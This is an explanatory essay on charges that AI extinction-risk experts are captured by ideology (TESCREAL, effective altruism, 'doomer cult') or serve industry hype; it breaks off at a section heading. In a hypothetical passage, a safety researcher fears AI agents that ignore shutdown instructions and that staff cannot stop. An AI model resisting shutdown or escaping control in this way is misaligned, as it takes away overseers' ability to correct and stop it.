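# Charges of ideological capture against AI risk experts: TESCREAL, "doomer cult" and industry hype

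## The experts, the movements around them and the three charges

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), and some executives who sell AI products, have warned for years that more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Since 2023, various critics have replied that these experts did not reach their conclusions from evidence. Some critics blame a worldview the experts share, which is the basic charge of ideological capture. Others blame commercial interests. The dispute began among academics and technology journalists, and by September 2026 the president of the United States had joined it.

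### The accused

The people facing these charges do different jobs. Some are university scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Some run nonprofits. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute. Others test AI models for dangerous abilities at organisations such as METR, write policy proposals, or do safety research inside AI companies. Critics also include company heads who issue the same warnings, above all Dario Amodei of Anthropic, among their targets.

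Their ties to the movements that critics blame vary widely. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, co-founded one of the first effective altruist organisations. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but The Standard's explainer on the movement called his personal and professional circle "entwined" with it. Karnofsky was once Amodei's roommate and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance.

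Hinton and Bengio are the usual examples of experts from outside these movements. Both did pioneering work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems, before effective altruism existed. Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age, partly to speak freely about the dangers, and partly, according to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He has since argued that companies with "enormous financial incentives" cannot regulate themselves, as NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* reports. Bengio spent years on the harms of AI systems already in use, and told the publication Obsolete that nobody has to choose between that work and concern about extinction. His outlook has shifted more than once, and in January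 2026 Fortune reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution for the largest risks.

Neither man seems to have said much in public for or against effective altruism or the rationalist community, so their standing as outsiders rests on their careers and the reasons they give for worrying.

### The movements and the labels

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most warnings of existential risk from AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system that would match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. People disagree about how to define AGI and how near it is.

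Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good. It goes back to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Reasonable people agree that you should ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, and Singer argued that because distance makes no moral difference, people should also make larger sacrifices to save lives in other countries. In 2007, as The Standard recounts, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls that the Oxford group found some charities to be hundreds of times more effective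 than others.

Some members then applied the same reasoning to time. If a life far away counts as much as one nearby, a life in the far future counts too, and there may be a great many of those. This reasoning led to longtermism, the ethical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For a longtermist, extinction is worse than almost any other disaster because it also prevents every later generation from existing, so even slightly reducing its probability matters a great deal. According to Singer, these members worried about nuclear war and bioterrorism as well as superintelligent AI, a danger that Alan Turing had raised in the 1950s. Some of them held that preventing extinction should come before any short-term concern.

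AI is on that list partly because of a neighbouring movement, the rationalist community, which formed around blogs such as LessWrong, where people study how to reason well. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The two movements share many members, and many people in both think in probabilities and consider preventing extinction a top priority.

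Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that many EA adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They believed that AI could do enormous good, but also that it had a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, lists the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, among the movement's patrons, and adds that EA donors financed the start of Anthropic. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an EA conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that he had at first found the movement's new focus on AI "a little bit off-putting", but now thinks he was wrong.

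EA has no leader or membership roll, so estimates of its size rely on what its organisations publish about themselves. Giving What We Can's *GWWC’s 2026 strategy* records about 1,100 new 10 percent pledges in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. Engagement with its programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025 after two years of moderate decline, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). The decline followed the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's most visible donors and is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

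Forlini cites a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement in which 70 percent of respondents lean left, 68.8 percent are men, 75 percent are white, and the average age is 32.4. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the views of roughly 1,850 of the same survey's respondents on causes. Around 70 percent rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that high. Global health dominated the early surveys, from 2015 on, while AI risk has risen steadily. The most engaged respondents and those who endorsed longtermism rated AI risk higher, while those more inclined to defer to mainstream experts rated it lower. Because people choose whether to take part, the survey may not represent the whole movement. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health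 has for many years received much more money than AI.

"Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for someone who thinks AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. It refers to a belief, so it fits Hinton about as well as Yudkowsky, though some critics use it as a synonym for "effective altruist". An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes most restraints on them. In 2022 some accelerationists adopted the name "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism, and they call their opponents "doomers" or "decels".

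### The two statements of 2023

Two public statements drew much of the criticism. One came from the Future of Life Institute, a Pennsylvania nonprofit that Elon Musk funded and advised, according to Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*. The institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

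The letter covered both near and distant dangers, with questions about propaganda and lost jobs followed immediately by one about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its footnotes cited both *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Bender and Gebru became two of the best-known critics of extinction warnings.

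Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the total had reached 31,810 by August 2026. Bengio signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. So did Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his doubts about current AI methods. Tallinn signed too, as did Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation close to the rationalist community. Hinton does not appear among the prominent names that the Institute listed in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), the leading AI companies' executives did not sign, and Musk was reportedly backing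 his own rival to ChatGPT.

Several of those executives did sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or any particular law, which may be why it attracted people who would not have signed the March letter. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Russell and Peter Norvig, who together wrote the standard textbook on AI. Professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The release also discusses the harms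 that AI already causes, which the Center called crucial to address.

Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories that day at more than 350 and asked why people release and keep improving a technology that gives them such grave fears.

### The three charges

The TESCREAL charge comes mainly from the academic left and from AI ethics, the field that studies the harms of systems already in use. Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as one tradition and argue that its believers, accelerationists and doomers alike, drive both the race to build AGI and the fear of it.

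A wider range of people have made the hype charge, though its early versions also came largely from critics of the technology industry. On the day of the extinction statement, Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use, Goudarzi reported. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to the harms AI causes now. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that doomsaying about AI's power served Altman's marketing. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the doomsaying was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for rules and gained a say when lawmakers wrote them. The worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation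 comes to serve the firms it should restrain. By 2026, investors and people on the right were making similar claims. Michael Burry, known for foreseeing the 2008 housing crash, suggested that AI companies wanted to hide a slowdown in progress or to raise their valuations before selling shares to the public, according to NDTV.

People who call the experts a doomer cult are mostly on the American right or accelerationists in the technology industry, although some former rationalists have described their own community in similar terms. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked groups, and the New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", as the Khaleej Times reported. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The attacks intensified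 in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Amodei called for slower development a few days later. Trump dismissed such warnings as a "hoax" by "Revolutionaries", according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), and a White House memo described EA's ideology as globalist and cult-like.

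These accusations are hard to reconcile. Critics who call the warnings hype imply that the speakers are insincere and talk of extinction for profit. Those who make the TESCREAL and cult charges assume the speakers are true believers, so sure of AI's power that contrary evidence no longer reaches them. NDTV reports that some safety researchers have given up millions in equity to leave the industry and speak freely, which is hard to explain as marketing but consistent with the cult charge. The accusers also disagree about policy, with most critics from AI ethics favouring tighter rules for AI companies and accelerationists favouring looser ones.

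A critic can hold both views without contradiction about different people, such as cynical executives and devout employees, but critics often apply both to the same people. In an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Sankar named EA as the ideology behind the AI safety movement, then used Bankman-Fried's case to argue that EA rhetoric can mask self-interest. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a piece in a partisan newsletter, accuses Amodei of seeking power for his "ideological bubble" and of building a cartel that would price smaller competitors out of the market.

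## The TESCREAL critique and its critics

Gebru and Torres came to their shared argument from different backgrounds. Torres first encountered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow the human condition, in the mid-2000s. Torres told Mindplex that their second published paper attacked transhumanism, yet Torres then spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where, TIME reports, she studies the technology industry's reliance on badly paid workers and the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI.

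Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space. In Truthdig's 2023 public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that their draft had become unmanageable because every time they named an influential person, they also had to list that person's movements. Torres then spread the term through essays on the news site Truthdig. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, as Torres noted in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023). The journal *First Monday* published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in April 2024.

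Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes what the authors drew on: the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Seven ideologies grew up one after another, and their common ancestor is the Anglo-American eugenics movement.
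2. They also share members, donors, values and a picture of the future, so they make up one bundle.
3. People who hold these ideologies founded, financed or inspired the leading AI companies, and the bundle therefore drives the race to AGI.
4. AGI has no defined purpose, so nobody can test it for safety as engineers test other products.
5. Researchers should therefore stop trying to build it and make tools for defined tasks.

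### The seven ideologies

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the modern movement dates from the late 1980s. Transhumanists want people to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman", as different from people today as people are from their distant ancestors. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the idea academic standing. These dates and most of those that follow come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated digest of the paper.

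Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 and named it after an imagined opposite of entropy. Extropians wanted intelligence, order and lifespan to grow without limit, and they trusted free markets over governments to bring that about.

One of them, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for people who expect a technological Singularity. The most influential version of the Singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved system does that research better and faster, and machines soon become far more capable than people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in a 2005 bestseller that the Singularity would come in 2045.

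Gebru and Torres use "cosmism" to mean the version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, not the older Russian cosmism. Goertzel's cosmists expect sentient AIs and uploaded human minds to spread through space and eventually re-engineer spacetime.

The last three movements in the acronym are the rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, a year before Goertzel's manifesto, so the acronym's order is only roughly chronological. The Centre for Effective Altruism opened in Oxford in 2011. Torres dates the term "longtermism" to 2017, although people had already been working on existential risk under other names for years. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism its "galaxy brain", because longtermists combined the themes of the other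 six into one account of what the future should be.

### Why nobody could test AGI for safety

The engineering part of the paper gets less attention than the eugenics part, though it may be stronger. A safety test compares what a product does with what its makers intended it to do, under conditions they have specified. Gebru and Torres call AGI systems "unscoped" because their builders cannot supply that specification. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Russell and Norvig's definition, as Globaia quotes it, is "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Neither definition includes a specific task, so a tester has no list of operating conditions, no acceptable error rate, and no way to say what people should not use the system for.

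Gebru and Torres say that products sold as steps toward AGI already have the same defect. Meta advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. The company withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass. A program that detects one crop disease or translates one language is different, since its makers can say in advance what counts as failure. Gebru and Torres also blame the race to build AGI for depriving such tools of funding. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had backed out because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, even though large models perform poorly in those languages.

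Some people who fear AGI accept the premise that nobody can specify exactly what it should do. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, a former engineer recalls a firm where everyone knew exactly what each part was supposed to do, such as output a given measurement every so many milliseconds, within set limits of noise and drift. The engineer writes that nobody knows what an AGI with the abilities of Jeff Bezos should be doing at any given moment, and that this is "the whole point" of building one.

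The engineer sees the missing specification as a problem that safety research has to accept, whereas Gebru and Torres see it as a reason not to build AGI. In practice, that puts them closer to people who want a moratorium on AGI than their language about doomers suggests.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument has limits, because engineers can partly test a system that has no single defined use. They test the parts of a general-purpose computer and guard against particular misuses, and organisations such as METR check AI models for particular dangerous abilities without first defining everything the models are for. Such checks can find a hazard but cannot show that no others exist, and Gebru and Torres seem to be right on that narrower point. The engineering argument does not depend on eugenics or on who belongs to which movement, so a reader can accept it while rejecting the whole TESCREAL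 grouping.

### Doomers and accelerationists in one camp

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, quotes Torres's verdict that doomers and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future, although most accounts treat the two groups as enemies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, some commentators explained the affair as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI development and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up. Torres discussed that explanation in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig.

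Torres means by this that both camps hope people will become digital, settle space and live indefinitely, and that they disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combines the two outlooks, arguing that "doom" is the default outcome of an AGI whose goals do not match human values, and that people should build one whose goals do. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, three months later. Gebru and Torres conclude that the hope of utopia serves to justify the race to build AGI, while the fear of apocalypse serves as a reason to trust only the right people to run it.

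This affects how much weight an expert's warning deserves. If Altman, Amodei and Yudkowsky all assume that AGI is feasible, near and enormously powerful, their agreement does not amount to three independent findings, because they could have taken the same assumption from the same circle. Gebru and Torres add that the language of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they sell unsafe products. They also say that attention to the apocalypse draws scrutiny away from present harms, which is the distraction hypothesis. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman made the related complaint that the quarrel between the camps hides the question of whose worldview companies are building into systems such as ChatGPT.

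Torres observes that the camps want the same future, but their disagreement over the probability of catastrophe is still a major one. Anyone deciding whether AI development should go ahead needs to know which camp is right about that probability, and their shared goal doesn't help settle it.

Gebru and Torres are also more careful about individuals than many people who cite their paper. Jaiswal reports their caveat that some people who want to build AGI do not hold the ideologies behind the race. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that people working on AGI may not know how close they are to the TESCREAL bundle. Someone who dismisses Hinton's warning by citing the acronym is therefore making a charge of ideological capture that Gebru and Torres did not establish, and would need evidence about Hinton.

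### Descent from eugenics

People who use the acronym tend to make four claims without distinguishing them: that the ideologies descend from eugenics, that the same people belong to them, that those people share a doctrine, and that this doctrine causes companies to build AGI. Each claim has different evidence and faces different objections.

The claimed line of descent begins with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that ability is inherited and in 1883 coined the word "eugenics" for a programme to improve the human stock. Positive eugenics meant encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and negative eugenics meant preventing others from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and officials in Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template.

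Gebru and Torres link eugenics to transhumanism through Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, shortly after he wrote that humanity could "transcend itself". The theologian Oliver Dürr makes the same connection in an essay for Seen & Unseen, calling Huxley the intellectual father of transhumanism. Dürr dates Huxley's use of the word to 1951 and quotes his complaint at a 1962 symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its hereditary quality was declining.

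According to Gebru and Torres, a second wave of eugenics followed once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Its supporters say that parents and individuals would choose enhancement without coercion, a position known as liberal eugenics. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

To show that the old prejudices survived too, the authors collect statements by leading figures. Globaia lists several of them by ideology:

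- On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, prominent members ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists.
- Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks in an influential 2002 paper.
- Leading rationalists cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many scholars reject as scientific racism.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score called PELTIV, which estimated a person's likely value to the long-term future partly from their IQ. The former effective altruist Carla Cremer reported that people earned points only above an IQ of 120, and that someone with an IQ of 100 lost them.

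Torres's Truthdig series started from an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 as a 23-year-old graduate student. Bostrom apologised for the email in 2023.

This evidence is strong for transhumanism but weaker for the movements later in the acronym. Effective altruists trace their movement to Singer's argument about poverty, which has no obvious debt to Huxley. Torres replies that Singer himself has eugenic views, and points to a book from the 1980s in which he defended ending the lives of some disabled newborns. Many people find that view abhorrent, but holding it does not show that Singer's ideas descend from Galton's. Similarly, PELTIV shows that one organisation tried out an ugly way of ranking people, but not where the idea came from.

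*Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same historical method to Gebru and Torres. It argues that their talk of a coming millennium itself echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If so, both sides' ideas have an ideological ancestry, but this doesn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Rejecting a warning because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, complicates the movement's ancestry by tracing it to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as twentieth-century eugenics.

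### The same people and the same donors

Bostrom is the authors' favourite example of social overlap. He co-founded the main transhumanist association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a Singularity and helped found longtermism. Torres calls him a close colleague of Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky was an Extropian too. He founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009.

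Gebru and Torres also trace the funding, using company records and press reports that Globaia collects. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. Demis Hassabis won Thiel's backing for DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Musk and Tallinn also invested early. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, later granted it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

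These records show that a fairly small circle of people founded and financed much of this world, but they need careful reading. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under xAI. The money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI, so the grant was not an investment in the company.

They also concern leaders and donors, and provide little information about ordinary members. "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them," said Oliver Habryka of LessWrong. The New Zealand politics writer Danyl McLauchlan observed that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but many effective altruists simply want to help the poor and are astonished to be accused of joining a eugenics conspiracy.

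"The TESCREAL Bundle" applies the term "TESCREAList" to anyone who appears to endorse any or all of the seven ideologies, so Habryka could qualify without ever having met a cosmist. But "any" includes someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets, while "all" describes Bostrom and perhaps a few dozen others. A critic who counts members by the looser test and then describes them by the stricter one makes the movement look both large and extreme.

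### Whether they believe the same things

Gebru and Torres base their case for a shared doctrine largely on quotations about the end of history. Pearce wrote of a "cosmic rescue mission" to abolish suffering throughout the universe. Kurzweil promised that illness would disappear. Altman has said that people will have unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade ends. Gebru and Torres compare this pattern to religious belief about the last days.

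Longtermists give the most exact version of this argument. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future digital people. On this reasoning, the value of reducing extinction risk is the number of future lives multiplied by the reduction in probability. Cutting the risk by one part in 10^40 would then be worth 10^18 expected lives, far more than anyone could save by working on present poverty. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill therefore suggested in 2019 that people evaluating actions could set aside effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

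The charge of ideological capture is strong here. If the stakes are that large, a person should worry about AI however small the probability of disaster, so evidence about AI hardly matters. Gebru remembers thinking "This is ridiculous" when she heard much the same argument over ten years ago. Someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else because so many people could live in the future.

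The argument is much less relevant to experts who think the danger is likely. Globaia reports that some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 percent or more, while Yudkowsky thinks doom from near-term AGI is more or less certain. At those odds, the risk to people already alive is enough reason for alarm, without counting trillions of future people. Whether the alarm is justified then depends on whether the probability estimates are right, which the longtermist calculation does not test.

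Even the definition of longtermism is in dispute. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present concerns in decisions. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, defines it as the belief that the long-term future is one of the most important considerations in ethics. Many more people hold Brennan's version, which does not require neglecting present needs, such as hospitals, for the sake of the far future.

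Brennan's main objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is that Torres treats separate movements as a monolithic ideology. An effective altruist can easily accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan also regards two of the acronym's seven ideologies, cosmism and extropianism, as nearly the same. The essay also discusses Torres's motives, calling the subject "a personal issue" for them because of their longtermist past. That history doesn't show whether Torres's argument is right, just as a researcher's friendships don't show whether their claims about AI are right.

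Brennan further accuses Torres of taking philosophical thought experiments out of context. Torres often cites a LessWrong post in which Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to endure fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to feel an eyelash in their eye. Anyone who simply adds up the discomfort must choose the torture, and Torres takes this to show how coldly rationalists think. But philosophers invent such cases to test where a principle fails, and answering one is not the same as recommending a policy. Brennan's objection is weaker when applied to Torres's criticism of Greaves and MacAskill, who were writing about how to evaluate real actions.

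Some critics on the left go further than Brennan. James Hughes, a sociologist, and Eli Sennesh wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that favours new technology and left-of-centre politics. They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. The philosophies do conflict in places. Extropians want markets and free individuals to steer technology, while Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres, if necessary, to prevent AGI. But "conspiracy theory" is an overstatement, since the TESCREAL paper describes mostly open influence, friendship and funding rather than a secret plan.

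Gebru and Torres have conceded part of the point. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru observed that the first four ideologies are transhumanist, but that the "REAL" ones (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) need not be. She thought they all shared the utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity. Torres replied that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian, though many are. Together, they had conceded that neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism, the two most likely candidates, is a belief that every member must hold. The ideologies still have a family resemblance, with those close together in the acronym sharing much more than those far apart. That is a respectable way to describe intellectual history, but it does not allow anyone to infer a particular person's beliefs from the label.

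### Whether the bundle drives the race

The causal claim matters most for AI policy, and it is the hardest to prove. Gebru and Torres write in their abstract that the normative framework behind "much of" the goal of building AGI has its roots in eugenics. Their best evidence comes from the field's beginnings. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to him, co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Gebru said that reading the book persuaded her that the link between eugenics and AGI was direct and not just an undertone.

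So believers helped start the race, and without their early money some of these companies might have begun later or not at all. But that doesn't show that belief keeps the race going. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI then grew to a reported $10 billion, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Profit explains that investment much better than cosmism does. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, yet Meta made Galactica, the paper's own example of an unscoped system. Gebru and Torres could answer that Meta was following a race that others had begun. That may be true, but it would mean that competition now drives the race, even if ideology started it.

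The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. One such strand dates from 1955, when the scientists who proposed the workshop that launched the field already wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Huxley popularised "transhumanism" two years later, and the Extropy Institute came more than thirty years after the proposal. Gebru has said that AI has had eugenicist undertones since the people who coined the term. If she is right, the ambition to match human thought is still older than the TESCREAL bundle, which weakens the case that the bundle produced it.

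Torres replied in 2026 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not the strands he says are missing. In a reference entry, Torres makes a more limited historical claim, that the movement became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. The record of founders and donors is evidence of that kind of influence. Showing that the ideology still drives the race would require some reason to think that companies would stop or slow down if their leaders gave it up.

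### A safety researcher outside the bundle

Suppose a researcher tests AI agents for a living. She cares about people alive now, thinks longtermism is a mistake, and doesn't want to become posthuman. She worries that within a few years companies will run agents their own staff cannot reliably stop, and that a great many people could die as a result.

The charge that these ideas descend from eugenics has little bearing on a researcher who worries that an AI agent might ignore an instruction to shut down. Some of her arguments may have reached her through Bostrom or Yudkowsky, although Alan Turing raised a similar worry in the 1950s. None of them depends on inherited ability or on ranking people. Julian Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society is no evidence about whether an agent will obey a shutdown instruction.

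The researcher probably does have social ties to the groups the critique names. A funder close to effective altruism may pay her salary, and some of her colleagues will read LessWrong. It is fair to ask whether she would lose friends or a job by changing her mind, and to look for people outside her circle who have checked her results. But her social ties cannot show that she is wrong, and she might have formed them because she was already worried about AI.

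Whether she shares TESCREAL doctrine depends on her reasons. If she expects AI systems to improve themselves in a runaway loop, she has adopted a forecast that singularitarians made famous. A critic can point that out, but then has to argue about whether the loop will happen, which is a question about AI research. If she relies on how agents behaved in her own tests, even that connection is weak, and she doesn't share the utopian vision or the calculations about future people.

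The causal claim can apply to her whatever she believes. If she works for a company that is building AGI, her presence may help it look responsible and attract staff, customers and lenient regulators. Gebru and Torres would call that co-opting safety, and they might be right about her even if she is also right about the danger. Her mistake would then be lending respectability to a dangerous project. Someone who used the acronym to dismiss her warning would miss this criticism, and also that the argument about unscoped systems gives her another reason to worry.

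### Smaller groupings

In 2026 Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, proposed a shorter list than TESCREAL. Like Gebru and Torres, he was puzzled by an industry that calls AI essential and inevitable but also says it could well exterminate everyone within a few years. He kept meeting rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists among both the developers of AI and the people sounding the alarm. He called them the "REL nexus" for brevity, adding that he did not know a better term.

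Marshall's label covers only the three movements that Gebru had set apart as not necessarily transhumanist. It leaves out the cosmists whom Habryka had never met and the movements with the strongest link to eugenics. Marshall is mainly claiming that the groups overlap socially, which is where the evidence is best. But the narrower label explains less, because the rationalists' reading habits and GiveWell's charity rankings reveal little about why Kurzweil or Goertzel looked forward to superintelligence.

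Torres and Gebru have tended to broaden the label instead. In 2023 they half-joked that they might have to add effective accelerationism to the acronym, making it even clunkier. They have since said that Trump's second presidency supports TESCREAL ideals, largely because of his alliance with Musk. Yet his White House has called effective altruism cult-like. Because the label covers both the president and the movement his staff attack, it can't be used to predict which side a person will take in a dispute about AI regulation. Marshall's nexus at least leaves Trump out, but it still doesn't account for outsiders such as Hinton and Bengio.

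## The charge that extinction warnings are industry hype

Critics who call extinction warnings hype suspect that AI companies gain from them. That suspicion doesn't depend on the TESCREAL genealogy or on what the speakers believe. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the appeal bluffing, but told the same magazine that most of the signatories meant well.

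An extinction warning could help an AI company in three ways. It could work as marketing, because a product that might end humanity sounds powerful. It could distract people from the harms the company already causes. Or it could lead to regulatory capture, if legislators respond with rules that the company can afford to follow and its rivals can't. Critics often make all three claims at once, but a company could gain in one way and not the others, and each would leave different evidence.

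### Marketing, distraction and capture

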